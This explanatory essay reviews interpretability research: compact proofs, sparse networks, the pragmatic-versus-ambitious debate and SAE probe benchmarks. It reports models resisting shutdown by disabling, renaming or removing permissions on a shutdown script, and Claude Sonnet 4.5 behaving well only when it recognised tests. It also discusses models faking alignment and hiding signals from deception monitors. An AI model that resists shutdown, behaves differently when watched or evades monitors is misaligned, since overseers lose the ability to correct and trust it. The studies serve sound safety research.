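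The guarantee falls because no explanation matches the weights exactly. The differences are small and look like noise, and the networks in fact get almost every answer right, but a proof can't rely on the errors cancelling out. If 10,000 errors each push the answer up or down by one unit at random, the total will typically be around 100 units. In the worst case it is 10,000, and the proof has to cover that case unless it includes information about how the errors combine. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle, since the worst case grows quickly as a network gains more components. One of their cruder proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

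Another obstacle is that a proof needs an exact definition of a right answer. This is easy to give when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for deciding whether a chatbot should refuse a request.

### Two explanations of the same network

Compact proofs have helped with the disagreement, mentioned at the start, between two research groups. Both groups studied small networks trained on the same kind of task. In the version discussed here, the network receives two ways of reordering five objects and must output the single reordering that gives the same result as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible reorderings, and so 14,400 pairs.

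*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes the two explanations. According to Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, the network turns each reordering into a matrix (a table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that best fits the product. According to Stander and colleagues, it works more like a process of elimination. For example, one neuron might detect whether the combined reordering moves the first object to third place. If it doesn't, the neuron makes the network favour answers that don't move it there either.

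Each explanation rests on a real pattern in the weights, and Wu's team found both patterns in every network they examined. But each leaves out an important step. The matrix explanation doesn't cover how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The elimination explanation specifies when a neuron's two inputs should cancel out, but many different weights would meet that condition, and some of them would make the network perform badly.

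Wu and colleagues found that the matrices also move a small set of points onto one another, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. There is at least one neuron for each pair of points, so five points require at least 25 neurons. They prove that a neuron's input weights show both of the earlier patterns only if the weights have this structure. If a network followed the new explanation exactly, a program could verify all 14,400 inputs by checking one. It would then only have to check that the real weights are close enough to the ideal ones.

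The team trained 100 networks and compared the guarantees:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Elimination (Stander and colleagues) | 0% | not given |
| Sets of points (Wu and colleagues) | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. The team found that many of the networks that failed didn't fit their explanation. For example, some were missing neurons for certain pairs of points. Without the networks they knew to be exceptions, the average rose to 91.7%.

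Wu's team obtained no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. That doesn't prove those explanations false, and the team accept that their proof for the elimination account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Their results suggest both earlier groups had noticed something true and mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

Chughtai's team was puzzled that networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The new explanation also accounts for this, because the common type needs at least 25 neurons and the rare type needs at least 100.

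Stander's team had tested their explanation the more usual way, by changing parts of the network, and got encouraging results. Wu's team repeated the tests on a network that could not have been working by elimination, and the results still favoured that explanation. The proofs were the stricter test in this case because they had to account for everything the explanation left out. But these networks have one hidden layer and do one mathematical task, and even for these the best explanation covered only about half of the networks.

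### Making the network itself simpler

All these methods take a finished network and look for a short description of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead train networks that should be easier to describe. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

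The description length of such a network depends mostly on its number of nonzero weights. Specifying each one's position takes about log₂ N bits, where N is the total number of possible positions. Making the network ten times larger with the same number of nonzero weights therefore adds only about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight. Gao's team found that enlarging a network in this way made it more capable and easier to interpret.

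The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without letting performance fall below a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another shows whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to predict the closing mark.

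Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. This short explanation led the researchers to predict that a long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use the same method, though different methods can produce the same mistake.

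At a given total size, making a network sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Sparse networks are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. Even in these networks, a researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they had chosen those circuits for their apparent simplicity.

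Studying a sparse network also explains only that network, while people mostly want explanations of the models they already use. Gao's team have begun training sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with added layers that translate between the two sets of activations, but they describe their results as preliminary.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks have a role that can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. The comparison includes one of Gao's coding models and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights. But a separate explanation for each of several million weights would be very long. Braun's team made the same objection to describing a network neuron by neuron.

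### The assumption that shorter is easier to understand

All this work depends on some link between short descriptions and human understanding. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, try to state that link mathematically in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026).

Gauderis's team separate what a network computes from how someone divides it into parts. Suppose a model names the animal in a picture and its colour, choosing from 20 animals and 10 colours. One could describe its possible answers with a single list of 200 combinations, or with separate lists of animals and colours, which have 30 entries in total. Both describe the same behaviour, but the second is shorter and shows that animal and colour are separate. The team call this kind of change a compressive refinement, which divides the network differently and shortens the description without changing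 what the network computes.

An explanation then needs bits for two purposes. The first is to describe the parts and how they connect, and a computer can work out how many bits this takes. The second is to put those parts into terms the reader understands, and the number of bits this takes depends on the reader. A refinement lowers the first number but may raise the second. The reader is worse off if a refinement saves 100 bits on describing the parts but the new parts take 150 more bits to explain.

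The team's central result is that a refinement gives a shorter explanation overall if and only if it reduces the first length by at least as much as it increases the second. This follows from adding the two lengths. They also show that a refinement always helps if the code for describing parts gives shorter descriptions to the divisions that people find easier to understand. They justify looking for such a code by appealing to a weak form of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system.

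They correctly stress that the mathematics holds even if the conjecture is false, but the guarantee applies only to a code that already ranks descriptions as readers would. Checking whether a particular code does this would require measuring how well people understand different descriptions of the same network. The theory doesn't include those measurements, and automating refinement in practice is left to future work.

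They say that compression has often produced interpretable results in practice, and cite Gao's and Braun's teams among others. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Gao's team mainly measured a network's interpretability by counting the connections in its circuits, which is itself a kind of length, though they also studied three circuits by hand. Braun's team checked whether they had recovered known mechanisms in toy networks.

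Bushnaq and colleagues came closer to testing understanding. They showed a language model judge several texts on which a piece of the network was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the researchers ignored weak activity, the judge did about as well with their pieces as with ordinary transcoder features. But a result from a language model judge doesn't show whether the pieces would help a person.

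## The case for usable explanations, and the reply

A philosophical tradition also supports the usability standard. It starts from the observation that people give explanations to answer questions, and that two people can use the same words to ask different questions.

### An explanation answers someone's question

Bas van Fraassen held in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. To understand the question, we need to know which fact the person asking wants explained, which alternatives they have in mind, and what kind of answer they would count as relevant, such as a cause or a purpose.

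Suppose a user and a developer both ask why a chatbot refused to answer a question about mixing cleaning products. The user wants to know why it refused instead of answering, while the developer wants to know why this version refused when the previous one answered. "Because mixing them can release poisonous gas" may satisfy the user, but it doesn't help the developer, since that was also true when the previous version answered.

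Van Fraassen described a case in which a shadow explains a tower's height. A man builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset, so explaining the tower's height requires mentioning the shadow. One could object that the man's wish for the shadow explains the height, and that a wish is an ordinary earlier cause.

Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more serious problem in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). If the person asking may choose what counts as relevant, anything can explain anything, so an explanation can satisfy its audience completely and still be worthless. For example, someone who thinks the positions of the planets are relevant could use them to explain why President Kennedy died on the day he did.

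In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that a good explanation depends on its audience but must describe a real causal pattern. She holds that any event belongs to many such patterns, and that researchers' interests determine which one they need. She also defends idealisations, which are assumptions that scientists know to be false, such as treating gas molecules as points with no size. These can make the relevant pattern easier to see. On this view, a simplified account of a neural network can be a good explanation in its own right.

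Oliver Buchholz's *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies a similar idea to explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable. Buchholz treats each method as a means to an end, so we can judge it only once we know what it should explain, to whom and for what purpose.

Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that researchers who want useful explanations don't need to invent a new standard. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, already has a measure of what information is worth:

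value of an explanation = expected cost of the best choice without it − expected cost of the best choices with it

Suppose a model misbehaves, and an engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that the cause is an unclear instruction and a 30% chance that it is something the model learned in training. Rewriting the instruction takes one day, but if the cause lies in the training, the problem will come back and take 100 days in all to fix. Retraining takes 20 days and works either way.

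Without an explanation, she should retrain, which takes 20 days, because rewriting takes an expected 30.7 days (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100). With a correct explanation, she rewrites in the first case and retrains in the second, which takes an expected 6.7 days (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20). The explanation therefore saves her an expected 13.3 days. But if a wrong guess lost her only 10 days, she would do best to try rewriting whatever the explanation was, so the explanation would save her no time even though it was just as true.

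The calculation needs a list of choices and the downsides of each. An engineer with a broken model can supply these, but a researcher who wants to know how language models represent meaning usually can't.

### Testing explanations with and without people

In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a widely used classification of tests for explanations. In the most demanding tests, real users do their actual work. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without an explanation of the model's advice. A good baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would help them.

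Such tests are slow and expensive, so researchers may instead give ordinary people a simplified task. They might ask people which of two explanations is better, or have them use an explanation to predict the model's output. In a harder version, people work out how an input would have to change to produce a different output.

The cheapest tests involve no people. Researchers pick a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, and treat it as a sign that people would understand the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters. Most results on short descriptions come from such tests, and researchers mostly haven't run those experiments first.

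### Why a DeepMind team gave up full reverse-engineering

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well for humanity, and it now chooses and judges its projects by that goal.

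Researchers turned to usable explanations partly because they were disappointed with existing methods. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail to capture some of a model's activations, and larger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed. When researchers disable one component of a network, others often take over some of its work, so researchers can't tell from the experiment what the component normally does. The behaviours that now matter most also involve long chains of thought and the use of outside tools, which make the computation much longer.

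The team's impression is that networks have some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rest. In terms of the two-part code, they have found some good short rules, but the list of corrections is still very long. The team are willing to use the rules without completing the list.

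The other part was that newer models do things worth investigating. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (roughly, acting against its developers' intentions), the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the resulting direction while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

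The DeepMind team point out that the researchers repaired a test that had stopped working while understanding very little of what was happening inside Sonnet. They also note that a direction from a single pair of prompts did at least as well as SAEs, which the field had worked on for years. But the team describe the result as an application, not a gain in understanding. No one had to read or use an explanation, so "useful" here includes methods that change what a model does as well as explanations that people can use.

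### What a proxy task is for

The team mainly fears fooling itself. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Nanda doubts he learned much in the first half of that year, because nobody could say what a slightly smaller reconstruction error was good for. The team learned more when it began asking what people could do with SAEs.

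A proxy task is meant to supply this kind of feedback. Researchers can't yet test whether a method will reveal the hidden goals of a future AI system, but they can train a current model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. To judge such a task, the team ask whether success would convince them that they had moved closer to their larger aim.

The task can be as simple as making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. In one project, two researchers compared a base model with a version of it trained to reason at length. Most of the large differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the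 reasoning model only signalled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team want such evidence stated in terms that don't depend on interpretability. "This feature seems to represent being in a test" is weaker evidence than "adding this direction makes the model blackmail people more often." Researchers may follow their curiosity first, but the team recommend checking after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, whether it has led to anything testable.

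The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought. These are quick, and each extra step in a complicated method is another chance to make a mistake. The team thinks rigour comes from trying to disprove one's hypotheses and from combining several sources of evidence. They no longer think that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its outputs.

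### The model that seemed to resist shutdown

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) that some models disabled a script that would have shut them down. OpenAI's model o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial runs. This could have been a sign of a drive to survive.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) investigated the same behaviour, mostly with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told the model to solve some maths problems on a simulated computer, using a command to fetch each one, and to submit all the answers at the end. When it fetched the third problem, it received a message that using the command again would shut the machine down. If it followed its instructions and fetched the next problem, it would be unable to submit its answers.

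The team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to use the command. Without advance warning, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. In the others, it tried to submit early, save its results or read the shutdown script, among other things. When the team warned Gemini that such a message might come and that it must allow the shutdown, it complied in 84% of runs. In some of the rest, it tried to rename the script or remove the permission to run it.

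The researchers then read the reasoning that Gemini wrote after the shutdown message. Whenever it failed to comply, this text mentioned a need to finish the maths task, or at least to save its progress. That suggested a simple explanation: the instructions conflicted, and nothing told the model which came first. If so, a clear order of priority should remove the resistance, and so should removing the conflict. If the model had a strong drive to survive, it should resist more when it had more to lose. The team therefore tried several versions of the task:

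| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 7% | not reported |
| Warning that it must allow shutdown | 84% | not reported |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% | 100% |

The Gemini figures come from 1,000 runs each, and those for the two OpenAI models from 500.

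Written reasoning may be unfaithful, but the researchers used it only to form a hypothesis. They then tested the hypothesis by changing the prompt, without looking at any activations. The explanation also does well by the compression standard, because one short sentence covers the results of several different changes in three models.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The clearer instructions changed two things at once. They put shutdown first, but they also told the model to keep using the command, because Gemini had sometimes stopped without issuing one, apparently to accept the shutdown. Some of the earlier "resistance" may therefore have been failed attempts to comply. Also, by the usual 95% standard, 1,000 runs without resistance are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The team say more runs might turn up some cases.

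Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade also told models to put shutdown before any other instruction. This mostly reduced resistance, but xAI's Grok 4 went from resisting in 93% of runs to 97%. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It reports that resistance depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

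Google DeepMind had tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own prompts. The team concluded that behaviour there depends too much on wording to be evidence about a drive to survive. That is fair, but conflicting instructions alone don't explain why Grok 4 resisted at least as often when its instructions gave shutdown priority.

Readers of the study also questioned whether the instructions were so unclear. One asked whether a student would hide their pen if a teacher told them to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who tried to take the pen have it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player told that picking up a key will end the game may well take this as part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning raised that possibility in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of the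 non-compliant runs with one, which were fewer.

Another commenter thought the team had missed the point. Staying switched on usually helps an AI system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. On this view, Gemini resisted shutdown because it would have prevented the model from finishing its task, and Gemini complied only because it currently prioritises explicit instructions over the task.

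A member of the team replied that this was a narrow form of the problem, tied to one task a user had set. He was more worried about models that try to preserve themselves whatever their instructions. He thought the worst outcomes would be much easier to avoid if developers could state goals and limits in plain words and the model obeyed. The commenter expected models to rediscover in each new conversation that staying on is useful, and doubted that developers could list every harmful shortcut in advance.

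Both accounts predict that the model will comply once its instructions clearly tell it to. The experiments count against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, but they can't show whether the model resists because its instructions conflict or because it tends to resist whenever doing so helps with its task. Other prompts or evidence from inside the model might distinguish the two.

### The case for full understanding

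Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author on the weight-sparse transformers work, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks claims that the vision is dead are greatly exaggerated.

His first argument applies to cases like the shutdown study, where different causes would produce the same behaviour. He compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values, rerun the program and guess from the result, but each attempt gives only a little information and may give a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's internal state as it runs, so the programmer may see at once that several assumptions were wrong. An AI system that was only pretending to share its developers' goals would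 behave well in every test it recognised, so Gao thinks we would need something like a debugger to find out.

His second argument is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. When people fix faulty software by changing settings at random until it works, the fix doesn't last. If we know why a safety method works, we can better predict which changes would break it, and may get some warning before it fails.

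Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can write down when they think a feature is active, replace its real activity with what their description predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can test a circuit by disrupting the rest of the network, or by swapping internal states that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and work up. He thinks the field should reward people for passing harder tests, even if their findings look no more impressive.

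He offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers described a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The circuits in his team's sparse networks explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison favours the newer work, because GPT-2 was an ordinary model rather than a sparse one.

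One commenter asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means a person can answer any question about a model, the commenter argued, it is impossible, because the model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind. Unlimited time for each question wouldn't help, since the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. If a well-supported but incomplete answer is enough, the commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter still wanted people to pursue most of these projects, partly because they seemed more likely to carry over to very different systems.

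Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the possible reward justifies the attempt. His first argument doesn't require full understanding, because a debugger is useful even to people who don't know the whole program. He does have to show that work aimed at complete explanations produces better partial ones. So far, his best examples come from small networks that his team trained for the purpose.

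### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, Yogesh makes a different objection. He distinguishes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something true about how a model works and one for whether a method improved a chosen result, such as how often a monitor catches deception. He fears that anyone who tries to keep both will end up keeping only the second, because a better number is easier to show than a better understanding.

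Interpretability research is then at a disadvantage because it competes with methods, such as better prompts, that don't require the extra work of studying a model's internals. The projects that survive are the ones that outperform these methods, whether or not they teach anyone anything. In his view, researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving its performance.

Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published the same month, which trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary words. Anthropic warned that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that descriptions may include things the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh concludes that the method fails to provide understanding and might also fail as a safety tool, since a monitor could report thoughts the model never had. His first conclusion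 is stronger than his second. The warning shows that false descriptions are possible, but only a test, which would be a proxy task, could show how common they are and whether the monitor still catches more than it misses.

The DeepMind team had anticipated some of this. They ask researchers to compare new methods against simpler ones, but for an insight into a model they mainly ask for a nontrivial prediction that turns out to be right. The hybrid that combined a base model with a reasoning model met this standard, and it didn't matter much whether another technique could have found the same thing. So the pragmatic position as written doesn't require every insight to be compared with a better prompt. Yogesh's worry is about how people would apply it, since a reviewer with little time may well favour whichever method scores higher.

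The team also report that Lindsey, whose work they hold up as a model, is wary of tasks during research and uses them mainly as a check at the end. His team began the Sonnet work by asking what would happen if they made the model believe it was in real use. They wanted an accurate measurement of how often the model misbehaves, and searching for the direction that produced the most misbehaviour would have ruined it.

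*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), by the computer scientist David Bau, defends research without a practical goal. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which were very useful. A few years later Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope. The Venetian senate doubled his salary because the telescope could show distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and found the moons of Jupiter.

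A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the arrangement of the planets for years and had a good reason to look at the sky. Bau agreed and changed the text. The corrected story fits the DeepMind team's position better than it first appears. The team says that researchers who only want scientific understanding can worry less about practical goals, but should still test their ideas against something objective. Galileo would have had trouble naming a use for the moons after two weeks, but other people with telescopes could check where they were.

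### How much time there is

The DeepMind team want their work to pay off within about ten years. They give special weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years, because they think those are the most important cases to influence. They would keep much of their approach even if AGI were 20 years away, because they believe long projects can usually be split into shorter steps that researchers can check.

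The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin doubts this for the most important discoveries. He also worries that work without a principled basis can do harm as easily as good. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce the risk substantially even if none solves the whole problem.

A supporter of Gao's post gave a more specific reason for patience. He considers a research programme promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI systems, even if it looks very limited now. If AI systems can do much of the labour, a programme that would take people decades might still finish in time. The dispute is therefore partly about forecasts. Someone who expects AGI in three years, with little help from AI before then, has good reason to side with the DeepMind team.

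### Whether findings carry over to new models

Both sides want results that will apply to future AI systems, but they disagree about which models to study. The DeepMind team prefer the most capable current models because these are closest to future ones, and are suspicious of very small models, whose quirks may not appear in others. Gao would begin with small networks because researchers can study them rigorously. He expects that researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series.

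Neither side expects many specific findings about one model to apply to later ones. The team say that most insights into today's models are valuable mainly because they show which methods work. Gao similarly hopes to find recurring structures that make the next network easier to analyse. The two sides disagree about whether a method that works on a small, simple network will work on a large, messy one, and whether a method that works on today's large models will work on models that have information about how people study them.

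The second problem is clear in a method where researchers write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. A commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that this may work now only because current models don't check for it. He suggested training a model to know about the method and then testing whether it still works. A co-author of the post agreed that this was reasonable for a narrow question, but doubted that freely exploring such an artificial model would reveal much about real ones.

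Supporters of ambitious work expect the problem to get worse. If developers use an internal signal to detect bad behaviour and then train the model to avoid triggering it, they may teach the model to hide the signal. One commenter on Gao's post thinks deep understanding would be more robust, because developers could correct the cause of the behaviour instead. No experiment in this debate has tested that claim, and the same training pressure might change the structures that a deep explanation describes.

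### Whether a task score can be trusted

The DeepMind team warn against trusting their own proxy tasks too much. If a test for lie detectors consists of cases where the model writes something like "I should lie now", a detector that only looks for such phrases will score very well but miss any model that lies without writing them. Researchers who keep improving a score will eventually exploit quirks of the test, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team propose to keep asking how the task could differ from the real goal, and to replace it when it does.

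Even the Sonnet result has a rival explanation. The direction the researchers subtracted might have represented something related to misbehaviour as well as the idea of being in a test. Subtracting it could then have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team don't think this happened, but the 8% figure can't rule it out without more evidence about what the direction represents.

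*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* turns this into a general argument, using the example of probes that detect deception. Researchers can train such a probe on a few examples without understanding how the model deceives. But before developers rely on it, someone has to show that it responds to deception and not to something that happened to accompany deception in the examples, such as a fictional setting. On this argument, the pragmatic approach only postpones the work of understanding until someone has to check the tool. That seems right for a probe that has to work on models nobody has tested yet. It is less convincing where developers can check the probe's answers against known cases similar to those it will be used on.

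Gao's tests of features and circuits also produce scores, and he expects researchers to find flaws in them, so more understanding doesn't remove the need for scores. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) replies to both sides. It agrees with the pragmatists that explanations have to be tied to actual behaviour and data, but argues that both positions are missing something.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, would use explanations to check test results, rather than the reverse. They point out that benchmark scores are snapshots of behaviour, and argue that knowing why a model does something can matter as much as measuring what it does. Explanations could then show whether a good score was deserved, as they might have when Sonnet scored 0%. But Lee and colleagues say this depends on our being able to trust interpretability, and the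 DeepMind team argues for proxy tasks because nobody should trust an explanation until it has passed some test.

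## Tests of whether explanations help people do things

In 2025, several groups compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods on practical tasks, the kind of test that Google DeepMind's team later recommended.

### Recognising harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help a classifier recognise that a user wants to do harm. They compared probes that could use only one or a few SAE features with a baseline linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results.

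The researchers expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples it learns from. A probe that uses a few meaningful concepts, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to pick up these accidental differences.

The training data had about 4,000 requests. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. Other requests contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as a count of its words. The unfamiliar data came from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms.

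The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and the best single SAE feature did worse. SAE probes with five or more features were close to perfect on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations helped, but not enough to match the linear probe.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of requests was active on question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a fix that the SAE had helped them make. They aren't sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

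Sam Marks of Anthropic disagreed about what the experiment shows. He thinks a linear probe might outperform even a perfect SAE, because using fewer concepts doesn't necessarily make a classifier generalise better. Nanda replied that he would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but that such a large gap suggests they failed to find the right concepts. He also said this result was only one of several reasons his team changed direction.

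A commenter objected that an SAE could describe the model correctly and still do worse than a probe on this test. A probe trained on labelled examples learns the researchers' idea of harmful intent, but an SAE might find the model's own, slightly different idea. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

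In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including senior author Nanda, ran a broader comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

One study tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help someone who trains several kinds of probe for each task, keeps the one that does best on validation examples, and then uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, this person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. An extra option can do harm when it performs better on the validation examples than it does on new data.

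The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabelling up to half of the training examples. They had expected SAEs to help most in these conditions, but found no meaningful improvement on average. SAE probes often did worse than linear probes on eight tasks where the new data differed from the training data.

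One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE feature with the description "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text. (The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The same feature scored 0.64 on French text, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The feature's description was short and fitted the English examples, but it was wrong about what the feature detects.

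The comparison also depends on how much effort goes into the baseline. Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used a whole text rather than only its last token. When Kantamneni's team tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the ordinary baselines on 19.6% of them. After the team built a baseline that also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

SAEs again seemed good at finding problems in data. A feature that responded to ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and the sentences it flagged were often ungrammatical. Another feature showed that, in a collection of human and AI writing, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. The team later found that an ordinary linear probe could have revealed both problems.

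Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* objects that such evaluations mostly use clean, well-labelled data and so may underestimate SAEs. This is fair of some tests, but those by Kantamneni and colleagues included wrong labels, scarce data and unfamiliar data. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has an interest in the answer.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

A probe only reads information, but people also want to change what a model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both reading and changing on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers in each model, 500 concepts were taken from lists of SAE feature descriptions. A language model then wrote examples for each concept, some that involved it and some that didn't.

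In the steering test, the researchers tried to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that discusses the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero.

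| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model, or changing the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

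The SAE features did poorly at detection even though the concepts came from their own descriptions. When the researchers chose features using labelled examples instead of descriptions, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. This suggests that the dictionary often contained a suitable feature but the description matched a different one. The AxBench team note that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract concepts. This matters because people looking for a feature usually have only its description to go by.

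Counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model, did almost as well on the detection test as the better methods. The test therefore depends partly on vocabulary, and a method can score well without capturing how the model represents a concept.

The steering results also show that a method can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Linear probes were among the best at detecting concepts but did worse than SAEs at steering. Choosing SAE features that were better at detection didn't improve steering. Changing the prompt was the best steering method. A new method that the team trained to do both tasks scored 0.543 on steering, well above the other methods that add a single direction to activations.

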